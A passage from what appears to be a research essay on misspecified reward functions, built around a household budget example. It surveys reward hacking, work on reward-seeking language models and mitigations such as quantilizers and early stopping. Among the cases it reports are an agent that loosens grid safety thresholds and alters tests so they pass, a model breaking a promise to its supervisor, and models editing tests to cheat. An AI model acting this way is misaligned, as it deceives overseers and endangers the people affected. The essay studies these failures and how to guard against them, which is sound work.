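|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (99, 1) | 30 | 25 |
| −1 | (76, 24) | 36.5 | 0 |

The small weight helps far more when the goods are complements, because the agent's formula then makes heating very valuable as it runs out. Leaving out a complement is therefore much worse than giving it a tenth of the correct weight, if the formula has the right ρ.

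It is less clear how often real agents can divert resources on the scale these models assume. In 2020, another NeurIPS referee rejected the whole set-up because its agent can take arbitrary actions, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write that it "remains unclear" whether harmful scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easily avoidable.

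But a specific task can still leave many opportunities for diversion. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This gives up the safety margin, which the reward left out. The case is hypothetical, but every step is an ordinary change to code that the agent has permission to edit.

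Wang and Huang argue that omissions will become more common as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, whether the agent used it properly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If all pairs interact, ten tools require at least 55 checks and twenty require at least 210, so a testing budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the checks. However, this counts possible omissions without weighing how much each one matters, and many may be harmless.

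## Does optimising harder make the error worse?

In the last two sections, the agent always maximised its proxy completely. Real training stops short of that, so what happens as optimisation increases also matters. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But the law's name covers several mechanisms, and with some of them harder optimisation keeps helping, though less than the scores suggest.

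### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

Suppose the household agent draws up 1,000 plans for the winter and carries out the one with the highest proxy reward. The plans' true utilities follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy adds an independent error from the same distribution, so proxy rewards have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the chosen plan's proxy reward averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. True utility and error have the same distribution, so each makes up half of that reward on average, and the plan's average true utility is 2.3.

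| Number of plans | Proxy reward of the winner | True utility of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

As the number of plans grows, the error in the winning score grows, but so does the winner's true utility. The winning plan is worth less than its score of 4.6, but more than a plan picked at random, which would have been worth 0. A noisier proxy widens the gap between score and true utility. If the errors had twice the standard deviation, the winner among 1,000 plans would score 7.2 and be worth 1.4, still more than a random plan.

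### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. Suppose the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has such heavy tails that about one error in a thousand exceeds 300. Choosing the plan with the highest proxy reward then yields an average true utility of 0.24 when there are two plans and 0.006 when there are 1,000. The plan chosen from 1,000 typically has a proxy reward of several hundred, nearly all of it error.

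Developers of language models usually try to limit such damage with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model's output probabilities from their starting values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors have light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high utility. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

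A policy can get round the penalty by making a rare answer with a huge error more likely. Suppose one answer in a million has an error of a million points. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 points to the average reward. Because 99.9% of the model's answers stay as they were, true quality hardly changes and the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, compared with 0.19 for always choosing the better of two answers. This doesn't work with normal errors, because the probability of an error of size x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The divergence needed to make such an error common therefore grows with x², while the reward grows only with x.

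Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error, although they warn that future sources of reward may differ. A CES function over a fixed budget can't produce such extreme scores, because its value never exceeds the largest quantity in the basket.

### A proxy that fails away from the data

True utility can also fall when the errors are modest but concentrated in the region that optimisation moves towards. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

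*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* includes a small numerical example. An untrained model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. People would accept these answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times this acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer earns slightly more than the good one.

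Training with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ means harder optimisation.

| Penalty weight λ | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| limit 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

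Training helps at first because it removes the mediocre answer, which is common and has a much lower reward than the others. The small difference in reward between the good answer and the bad one starts to matter only later. By then the proxy reward has almost stopped rising, so its curve gives little warning. Checking ordinary answers would not have helped much either, since reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88 across the untrained model's output. The outcome is also sensitive to the bad answer's score on the spurious feature. If that score were 0.9 instead of 1.0, the bad answer's reward would be 0.60, and harder training would lead to the good answer.

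Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the optimisation of general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit set on principle. The example supports the first claim, because the outcome depends on an answer that appears only 2% of the time. They also consider it the plausible default that true utility eventually falls as the proxy rises, since the errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't tell us how often the reversal happens, and the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found are some evidence against that default.

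Marklund and colleagues prove a result in the same direction for agents that maximise a fixed function of outcomes. Under their assumptions, random behaviour is harmless, but an extremely capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward almost always produces a worthless outcome. Preventing this would require a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. The result concerns agents with a vast range of possible outcomes. An agent that can only split a budget between food and heating needs far less information to be safe.

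### What the measurements show

In the classic experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could measure true reward as well as proxy reward. As the KL divergence K grew, true reward rose roughly with √K and then declined. We would expect the rise from the first table, because the best of N normal draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N nats.

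Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the result depends on the amount of preference data. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the true gain at the number of answers that maximised it. This gain grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when noise had changed a third of the labels.

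The slow growth is well supported, but the exact curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The proxy can do no better than find the best of those 2M. If all of them are relevant to the prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only 37%. The divergence worth using grows with log M, so each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The theorem limits how much a designer can gain, but it doesn't show that true reward must fall with further optimisation.

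*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions, and its true performance fell early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while correct answers on 84 test questions dropped from 42 to 28. By the end, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it used to get right, and got 4 right that it used to get wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. However, the correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero for most of the training, so the proxy looks more like a measure that was poor throughout than a good one that became worse under optimisation.

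### A formula with two numbers or a network

Cross and colleagues prove that testing a proxy's accuracy at randomly sampled states cannot rule out a disastrous proxy. In their model, states of the world are points in a box, and value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. A proxy passes if, at a randomly sampled state, the probability that it differs from true value by more than α is below β. They show (Theorem 5.1) that for every true value function, however small α and β are, some proxy passes and still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst state.

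The construction starts from the true value function and adds a thin spike at its worst state, giving that state a score of 1. It also has to lower the rest of the function slightly so that the spike is the only maximum. If the spike is thin enough, random samples will almost never land on it.

A railway junction illustrates a version of the theorem for finite worlds. Its two switches have four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. A value function that is right about the other three but gives the crash the top score is catastrophic. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a single error can still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues don't consider the spiked proxy natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

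A spike requires a function that can bend anywhere, as a large network can. A CES function can't, because changing ρ or a weight to raise one basket's score changes the scores of nearly all the others. Its error comes from having the wrong overall shape, so the error is spread across all baskets.

This example again uses the resident with ρ = −1 and a winter budget of 100, for whom heating costs four times as much as food. The agent draws some random splits of the budget and picks the basket with the highest proxy reward. One proxy is a CES function with ρ = 0.5, and the other is a network that matches true utility exactly, except that it gives its top score to baskets with less than a thousandth of the budget spent on heating. The table shows the average true utility of the chosen basket, which could be at most 22.2.

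| Baskets drawn | CES with the wrong ρ | Network with a spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

With the wrong CES function, using the proxy to choose between just two baskets gives lower true utility than spending the money at random. Nearly all the loss occurs within the first ten baskets, and then it stops growing. The network does far better under weak optimisation, but its true utility collapses once the agent draws enough baskets to hit the spike. The comparison favours the network, which in practice would have many small errors as well. It also disadvantages CES, because true utility would have settled at 20 with ρ = 0 in the proxy.

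The wrong CES function is much easier to catch than the network's spike. Its scores are off by more than 0.1 for 63% of baskets with two units in total. If the resident could put a number on each basket, five random checks would miss the error less than 1% of the time, while a thousand would miss the spike 37% of the time. A designer also knows that a CES function is likely to be wrong at very unbalanced baskets, whereas a spike could be anywhere. With many goods, a spike can be wide and still take up little of the space. One that covers half the range of each of ten quantities takes up less than a thousandth of it.

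An agent that maximises CES also never wastes money, while a network could give its highest score to an empty basket.

A designer who chooses CES over a network gives up the chance to correct the function's form with more data. If the resident has a minimum need for food, a plain CES function can't represent it however many comparisons are collected, while a network can learn it from comparisons of baskets with little food. The rigid form also lets CES work with few answers, because each comparison carries information about every basket, including those nobody compared. CES is probably the safer choice when there are two or three goods and the resident will answer questions about extreme baskets. But for something like the quality of a chatbot's answers, nobody knows which quantities to put into the formula.

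### Who treats the reward as the target?

So far, a proxy has become a target because the designer selects by it, which doesn't require an agent with aims. The winning score would still be too high if a random generator had produced the thousand winter plans. The designer can make things worse by also judging success by the proxy, since the proxy reward in the three-answer example rises all the way to the worst result.

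The trained agent itself may also come to pursue reward, though training it on a reward doesn't guarantee this. Maier and colleagues point out that limited models, finite data and incomplete search leave a gap between the objective and what the trained system does. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

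*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a language model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

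Such tests are unreliable because a model may recognise them. Ordinary behaviour doesn't always reveal whom the model serves either, since serving the grader and serving the developer look the same whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing code and another party, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. The documents described two opposed parties because, in early trials with only one, models inferred that everyone else shared that party's preference.

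They applied this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its response to conflicts between other parties changed much less.

They also tried a conflict over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

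| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

More training on reward made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This is good evidence about one training run and mostly short coding tasks, but how far the result extends is less clear. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

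A check on other models supports the method. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style feature, both models shifted further towards the grader on average than their unmodified versions did (86 percentage points against 33 for one model, and 15 against 2 for the other). Cheating still differs from reward-seeking, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study. A model can pick up a habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader.

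Reward-seeking can cause harm even if the utility function is exactly right. Suppose the designer knows the resident's weights and ρ, and the program reads the amount of heating from a meter. During training, high readings coincide with warm rooms. An agent that learned to pursue the reward could later raise the reading by heating the flat with the windows open or by tampering with the meter. A CES formula does not prevent this, because the error is in the meter reading it takes as input.

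## What can a designer do when the fitted utility is probably wrong?

A designer can lock the meter so that the agent can't tamper with it. A wrong estimate of ρ is harder to guard against, because nothing in the flat looks broken. But the designer often knows before training that the estimate is unreliable, and can plan for that.

### Keeping the uncertainty

The resident again has 100 units of money and equal weights on food and heating, which have prices of 1 and 4. If the data leave ρ = −1 and ρ = 0.5 equally likely, the designer can reward the agent with the average of the two utilities instead of picking one. The table shows what share of the best achievable utility the resident keeps in each case.

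| What the agent maximises | Food | Heating | Kept if ρ = −1 | Kept if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility with ρ = 0.5 | 80 | 5 | 42% | 100% |
| Utility with ρ = −1 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100% | 78% |
| Average of these two | 46.7 | 13.3 | 93% | 88% |
| Utility with ρ = 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 90% | 90% |

Averaging avoids the large loss in the first row and loses fairly little in either case. Guessing ρ = 0 would have done almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding an extreme value. Unlike a fixed guess, though, averaging adjusts the compromise automatically when new answers make one value more likely.

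Averaging the two functions only makes sense if they share a scale. The CES formula supplies one by convention, since 20 units of each good score 20 whatever ρ is, but the designer can't confirm from purchases that the resident would value that basket equally under both hypotheses. If the designer multiplied the ρ = 0.5 function by ten, it would rank all baskets as before, but the agent would buy 75 units of food and 6 of heating, as if that function were ten times as likely. The resident would then keep only 52% if ρ is −1. Averaging the logarithms of the utilities solves this problem, because multiplying a function by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm. The agent then buys 44 units of food and 14 of heating. But averaging logarithms also makes the agent more cautious, which the resident may not want.

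Averaging the two functions doesn't help if both are wrong. Suppose the pipes freeze if the flat gets less than 15 units of heating over the winter. Neither function includes this threshold, so the agent buys 13.3 units and the pipes freeze. Observing more purchases would only shift probability from one wrong function to the other.

A more cautious designer could have the agent maximise the lower of the two utilities. For any basket, CES utility never falls as ρ rises, so the lower one is always the utility with ρ = −1. The agent would therefore act as if ρ were −1, even if the designer thinks that value has a 1% chance of being right. The designer could instead have the agent maximise the smaller of the two shares in the table. The best basket is then in the last row, which keeps exactly 90% in both cases.

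Another option is to rely less on the reward where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures how much several estimates of an action's value differ and how much annotators disagree about its reward, then gives the reward less weight where these differences are large. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests against nine other algorithms, although the annotators were simulated.

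In the household example, a simple version would subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. With two equally likely functions, the standard deviation is half the gap between them. Subtracting it once gives the lower utility, which is the worst-case rule. Subtracting half of it is the same as giving ρ = −1 a probability of 75%. The multiple sets how far the designer moves from averaging towards the worst case. If the designer instead multiplies uncertain rewards by a fraction, negative rewards need care, because halving −10 gives −5 and makes a doubtful action look better.

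Singha assumes that the expected error in the reward is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement, so where the models and annotators agree, the reward should be about right. The assumption fails when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose the designer fits ten CES functions with a prior that excludes complements, and the resident's ρ is −1. With enough data, all ten estimates of ρ will be just above 0, and all ten functions will value 80 units of food and 5 of heating at about 20. The resident would value them at 9.4. Neth raises a similar objection to requiring good results on every proxy in a set, since all the proxies can miss something that nobody can measure.

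### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer can also have the agent treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent starts with a set of candidates for the true utility function. For each one, it works out how likely a designer with that aim would have been to write this particular reward, given the situations the designer had in mind. This assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations. The agent then updates its beliefs and acts cautiously where the remaining candidates disagree.

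Suppose the designer wrote a reward with ρ = 0.5 and tested it when food and heating cost the same. Every ρ below 1 leads to the same basket at those prices, so a designer who wanted ρ = −1 could just as easily have written this reward. The agent therefore learns nothing about the intended ρ from the stated one, and if the price of heating later quadruples, the agent should still treat both values as possible.

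The stated ρ is stronger evidence of what the designer wanted if the designer tested the reward at prices of 1 and 4. If the designer chose between formulas with ρ = −1 and ρ = 0.5 by the logit rule, with utility differences multiplied by 0.2, someone who wanted ρ = 0.5 would have picked that formula 80% of the time, and someone who wanted ρ = −1 would have picked it only 7% of the time. If both aims were equally likely beforehand, an agent given the formula with ρ = 0.5 can be 92% sure that the designer wanted that value.

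This depends on the designer noticing what went wrong in the tests. If the designer checked the food deliveries but never the heating, the agent will treat any problem with the heating as intended.

*Assistance games*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, extend the idea to a continuing interaction. The person and the agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the agent has to learn it from what the person does and says. This gives the agent a reason to ask questions. With the two values of ρ equally likely, the averaging agent expects a utility of 24.1. If it could learn ρ before shopping, it would expect 26.7. It should therefore be willing to pay nearly 10 of its 100 units of money to learn ρ.

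An agent that is certain of the wrong ρ would see no value in the same answer. Assistance games protect the resident only while the agent still considers the truth possible, and the agent's model of people determines how quickly its uncertainty shrinks. Singha objects that these games require strong assumptions about human rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual assumption is doubtful. The logit rule treats mistakes as random noise, but people's mistakes are often systematic. People react to how a question is framed, for example, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. A designer can add the known biases to the model, but the agent will mistake any bias left out for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that asking more questions doesn't remove this problem.

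### Quantilizers

The designer can also accept that the proxy is wrong and optimise it less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that chooses at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer first needs a base distribution of actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks randomly from the top 10%, in proportion to their base probabilities.

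A 0.1-quantilizer can make no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected loss from anything the proxy misses is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 of a household's usual plans leads to a disaster that loses 1,000 points, and that plan has the highest proxy score. An agent that imitates the household loses 0.1 points on average, and the quantilizer loses at most 1 point on average. An agent that maximises the proxy chooses the disaster every time.

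The same limit constrains the rare answers that the KL penalty failed to prevent. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most one in 100,000, not to one in a thousand.

A quantilizer also reduces the harm from a wrong ρ. Suppose the household usually buys between 10 and 20 units of heating, with every amount equally likely, and spends the rest of its 100-unit budget on food. The proxy, with ρ = 0.5, ranks the smallest of these heating purchases highest, so the 0.1-quantilizer buys between 10 and 11 units.

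| Agent | True utility if ρ = −1 | True utility if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the household | 20.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 17.8 | 29.5 |
| Maximises the proxy | 9.4 | 31.25 |

The quantilizer gets most of the benefit of optimisation if the proxy is right. If the proxy is wrong, it does much better than the maximiser but worse than plain imitation.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when quantilizers offer the best guarantee. He splits true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part the designer left out. Let k be the most that the hidden part can lower performance, on average, under the base distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, a q-quantilizer's performance is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee if the designer picks the best q. The best q may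 be 1, in which case the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution.

In the household, the hidden part is the resident's true utility minus the proxy. If the weights are right and the proxy's ρ is too high, the hidden part is never positive, so the theorem applies. But the guarantee is weak. When the true ρ is −1, the hidden part averages −4.9 over the household's usual plans. The guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer allows a loss ten times that large, which is more than its whole proxy reward. Its guarantee would be better than imitation's only if the average hidden loss under the usual plans were below about 0.4.

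If the proxy's ρ is too low, the hidden part is never negative. The resident's utility is then at least as high as the proxy reward, so maximising the proxy gives a useful guarantee without quantilizing. With a proxy ρ of −1 and a true ρ of 0.5, for example, the proxy reward is 22.2 and the true utility is 24.3. Carey proves that when the hidden part can be large and positive but only slightly negative, either full optimisation or imitation gives the best guarantee. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this case fits fully general, autonomous tasks, because their effects can spread widely.

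Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the reward measured how far it leaned forwards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by copying the human-controlled runs that scored highest on the flawed reward. They beat the ordinary agents in all three games, but only one quantilizer, which copied the top 1% of runs in the hopping game, clearly beat imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, one of which, video pinball, was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

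The designer has to choose a source for the quantilizer's base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe, but also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The household's past purchases are a reasonable source while prices stay the same. If heating becomes four times as expensive, the household may be unable to afford its old plans, and the designer has to guess what it would normally do at the new price.

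Repeated decisions weaken the protection too. If an agent quantilizes each of ten weekly decisions separately, with q = 0.1, it can make a particular ten-week sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. That matters if a plan is harmless for a week but harmful for ten. MIRI notes that Taylor had already found that quantilizers can behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the idea to choosing a whole policy and treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward at each step.

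### Stopping early

A simpler way to optimise less is to stop training, or switch the agent off, when things start to get worse. Neth calls this "chill optimization" and considers it plausible, particularly for public policy. Karwowski and colleagues suggested a similar rule for reinforcement learning in 2024.

Stopping early works if true utility rises before it falls. In the example with three kinds of answers, a designer who stopped at the right time would have kept the early gain and avoided the later collapse. Stopping early would not have helped with the household agent that chose among random baskets using the wrong CES function, because that agent did worse than chance from the start.

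The designer only needs to know whether true utility is going up or down, not how high it is. Neth points out that even this can be hard to tell. The effects may take time to appear, as when a cold flat slowly becomes damp. True utility may also fall for some other reason, such as a harsh winter, and the designer would then switch off an agent that was helping. The agent must also allow somebody to switch it off.

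Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be useful even when the proxy carries very little information about what the designer wants. Their agent maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for departing from the best policies available without any information. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some penalty weight give a better result than those policies. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem shows that such a combination exists but does not show how to find it. They add that restraining an agent also limits the good it can do.

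### Changing the proxy along the way

If a fixed proxy eventually fails, the designer could keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add regular check-ins to their model, at which a person can change the proxy or switch the agent off. Check-ins aren't enough by themselves, because in the worst case the agent might cut the heating drastically to get slightly more food, which still raises a proxy that counts only food. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an uncounted attribute only as far as it must to raise a counted one.

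The *sensitivity* of an attribute is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost. In the household, this is the extra utility from spending one more dollar on a good. If the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, an efficient agent raises true utility, at least for small changes. The person updates the list of counted attributes at each check-in.

Suppose the resident has ρ = −1 and starts with 20 units of each good. Food has four times the sensitivity of heating, because the quantities are equal and food costs a quarter as much. The designer therefore rewards only food, and the agent starts moving money from heating to food. True utility rises from 20 to a peak of 22.2, when the resident has 33.3 units of food and 16.7 of heating and the sensitivities are equal. If the designer doesn't change the reward, true utility then falls, returning to 20 when the resident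 has 50 units of food, and keeps falling after that. The agent must therefore work slowly enough for the designer to react.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the process reaches the best feasible state if the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive attributes and the agent holds the others constant. With only two goods, this proxy would include both.

Neth objects that the method requires measurements the designer lacks, which is why a proxy was needed in the first place. The designer must be able to measure every attribute, because any of them may have to enter the proxy at some point. Sensitivities depend on true utility, which the designer doesn't know, and the agent can't easily hold unmeasured attributes constant. The proof also relies on Compactness, which Neth had already criticised.

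The objection about true utility is less serious for the household. Suppose the resident has 40 units of food and 15 of heating. To find out which good has the higher sensitivity, the designer can ask whether the resident would give up a little food for a quarter as much heating, which costs the same. Someone with ρ = −1 would say yes, and someone with ρ = 0.5 would say no. The answer shows which way to push the agent without a utility function, whereas a designer who calculated the sensitivities from the wrong ρ would push it the wrong way. But the designer can only ask about goods they have thought of. If the new boiler schedule keeps the resident awake and nobody has listed noise as an attribute, questions about food and heating won't reveal the problem.

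### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that matching a person's preferences is the wrong goal for most AI systems. People build their preferences from reasons and values, often while they are deciding, and some choices involve values they can't weigh against each other. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. A resident who has spent three winters in a cold flat may stop asking for heat, which would look like a taste for cold rooms in a CES function fitted to the third winter. An agent that maximises current preferences might also change them in ways the person would not have wanted.

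They propose that designers align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects negotiate. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which can differ from doing whatever its user currently prefers. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works partly like this, because the people who compare answers usually judge them on criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness rather than on which answer they would personally prefer.

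Their criticism is much weaker for narrow tasks. They accept a single numerical reward where people are willing to trade off their values, such as when buying groceries. By that test, a CES reward is acceptable for splitting a budget between food and heating but would be a poor guide for an agent that ran the resident's whole life.

A standard can also reflect knowledge that is missing from the choice data. A property manager knows that pipes freeze, and would set a minimum of 15 units of heating. An agent that obeys this minimum and otherwise maximises the proxy with ρ = 0.5 buys 40 units of food and 15 of heating. This protects the pipes and keeps 98% of the achievable utility if the resident's ρ is −1, and 83% if it is 0.5. When ρ is −1, the minimum does better than averaging, without anyone having to estimate ρ.

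However, somebody has to choose the 15, and a standard can be wrong in the same ways as a utility function. It becomes another proxy once a designer turns it into a score and trains on it. For example, the medical rubrics were meant to describe what a good medical answer contains, but they gave too much credit for reminders to drink water.

Some researchers go further and deny that a person has one true utility function for a proxy to match. On this view, any function inferred from behaviour depends on the observer's choices, such as which statement to believe when someone says different things on different days. If so, it may seem that a proxy can't be wrong, because there is no true function to compare it with.

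A proxy can fail even if there is no true utility function. Neth's condition for an agent leaving things worse than it found them requires only an ordering of outcomes, and the ordering can be incomplete. A resident may be unable to say whether 50 units of food and 12.5 of heating are better than 33.3 of food and 16.7 of heating, but still be sure that both are better than 100 units of food and no heating. That is enough to show that an agent that buys only food has made a mistake, though measuring the size of the mistake, as the percentages in the tables do, requires a utility function.

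The designer also cannot avoid the problem by requiring only that the agent's choices be consistent. Consistent choices maximise some utility function, but as Neth points out, it may not be one that anybody wants. For example, an agent that always spends the whole budget on food is consistent.
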